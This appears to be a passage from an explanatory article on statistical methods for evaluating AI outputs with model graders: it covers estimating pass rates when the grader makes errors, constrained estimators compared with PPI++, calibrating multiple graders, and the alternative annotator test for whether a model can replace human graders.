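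Their method jointly estimates the model's failure rate, the share of bad replies that the grader catches, and the share of good replies that it wrongly fails. It looks for the combination that makes the observed verdicts most probable, while keeping the last two within limits derived from the labelled replies. In the example, the grader caught 40 of the 68 bad replies and wrongly failed 4 of the 132 good ones. The researchers' 75% intervals would then keep the share of bad replies caught between about 52% and 65%, and the share of good replies wrongly failed between about 2% and 6%.

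The best combination here already lies within these limits, so the estimated pass rate is 67.4%, the same as with *PPI++*. The limits matter when labels are scarce or happen to be unrepresentative, because an unrestricted method might then produce an unlikely error rate.

Limits that exclude the true rates bias the result, and more data won't remove the bias. If the method assumed that the grader catches 65% of bad replies when it really catches 59%, its estimate of the failure rate would be about three points too low, even with a million verdicts. When failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate most. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random variation, so the theorem about unbiased methods doesn't apply to their method.

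On sets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, the gain was modest. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than its competitors', roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. A version that groups replies by the grader's confidence and estimates error rates for each group cut the error by up to about 30%. The benefits were largest with few labels. The theory covers fixed limits and doesn't yet justify setting them from the same labels used for the estimate.

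*Calibrate, Don't Curate* finds that with several graders, it is usually better to keep them all and use the labels to calibrate each one than to use the labels to find the best one. A calibrated grader is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%.

### Can a model replace a human grader?

Researchers sometimes want to know whether a model can replace human graders. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) object that researchers usually report a figure such as an F1 score of 0.6 without any rule for whether it is good enough. Their test requires at least three people who have graded the same 50 to 100 examples. It checks whether the model's grades are at least as good as those of a person chosen at random from the group, after allowing for the model's lower cost.

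A grader can be considered good if its scores are close to the other graders' scores. Suppose three people score an explanation of the road map at 2, 4 and 5, and the model scores it at 4. The model's score is closer to the 4 and 5 than the first person's score of 2 is. The average advantage probability is the chance that the model's score is at least as close to the other people's scores as a randomly chosen person's score is.

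The study tested six models with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Each dataset had up to 24 combinations and one success was enough, so this result doesn't mean that a typical model would pass. A team that picks a combination this way should test it again on new examples.

Whether a model passes the test also depends on which people it is compared with. A model that is a fair substitute for three hurried crowd workers may be a poor one for three specialists. Calderon and colleagues provide a version of the test that compares the model with a single expert.
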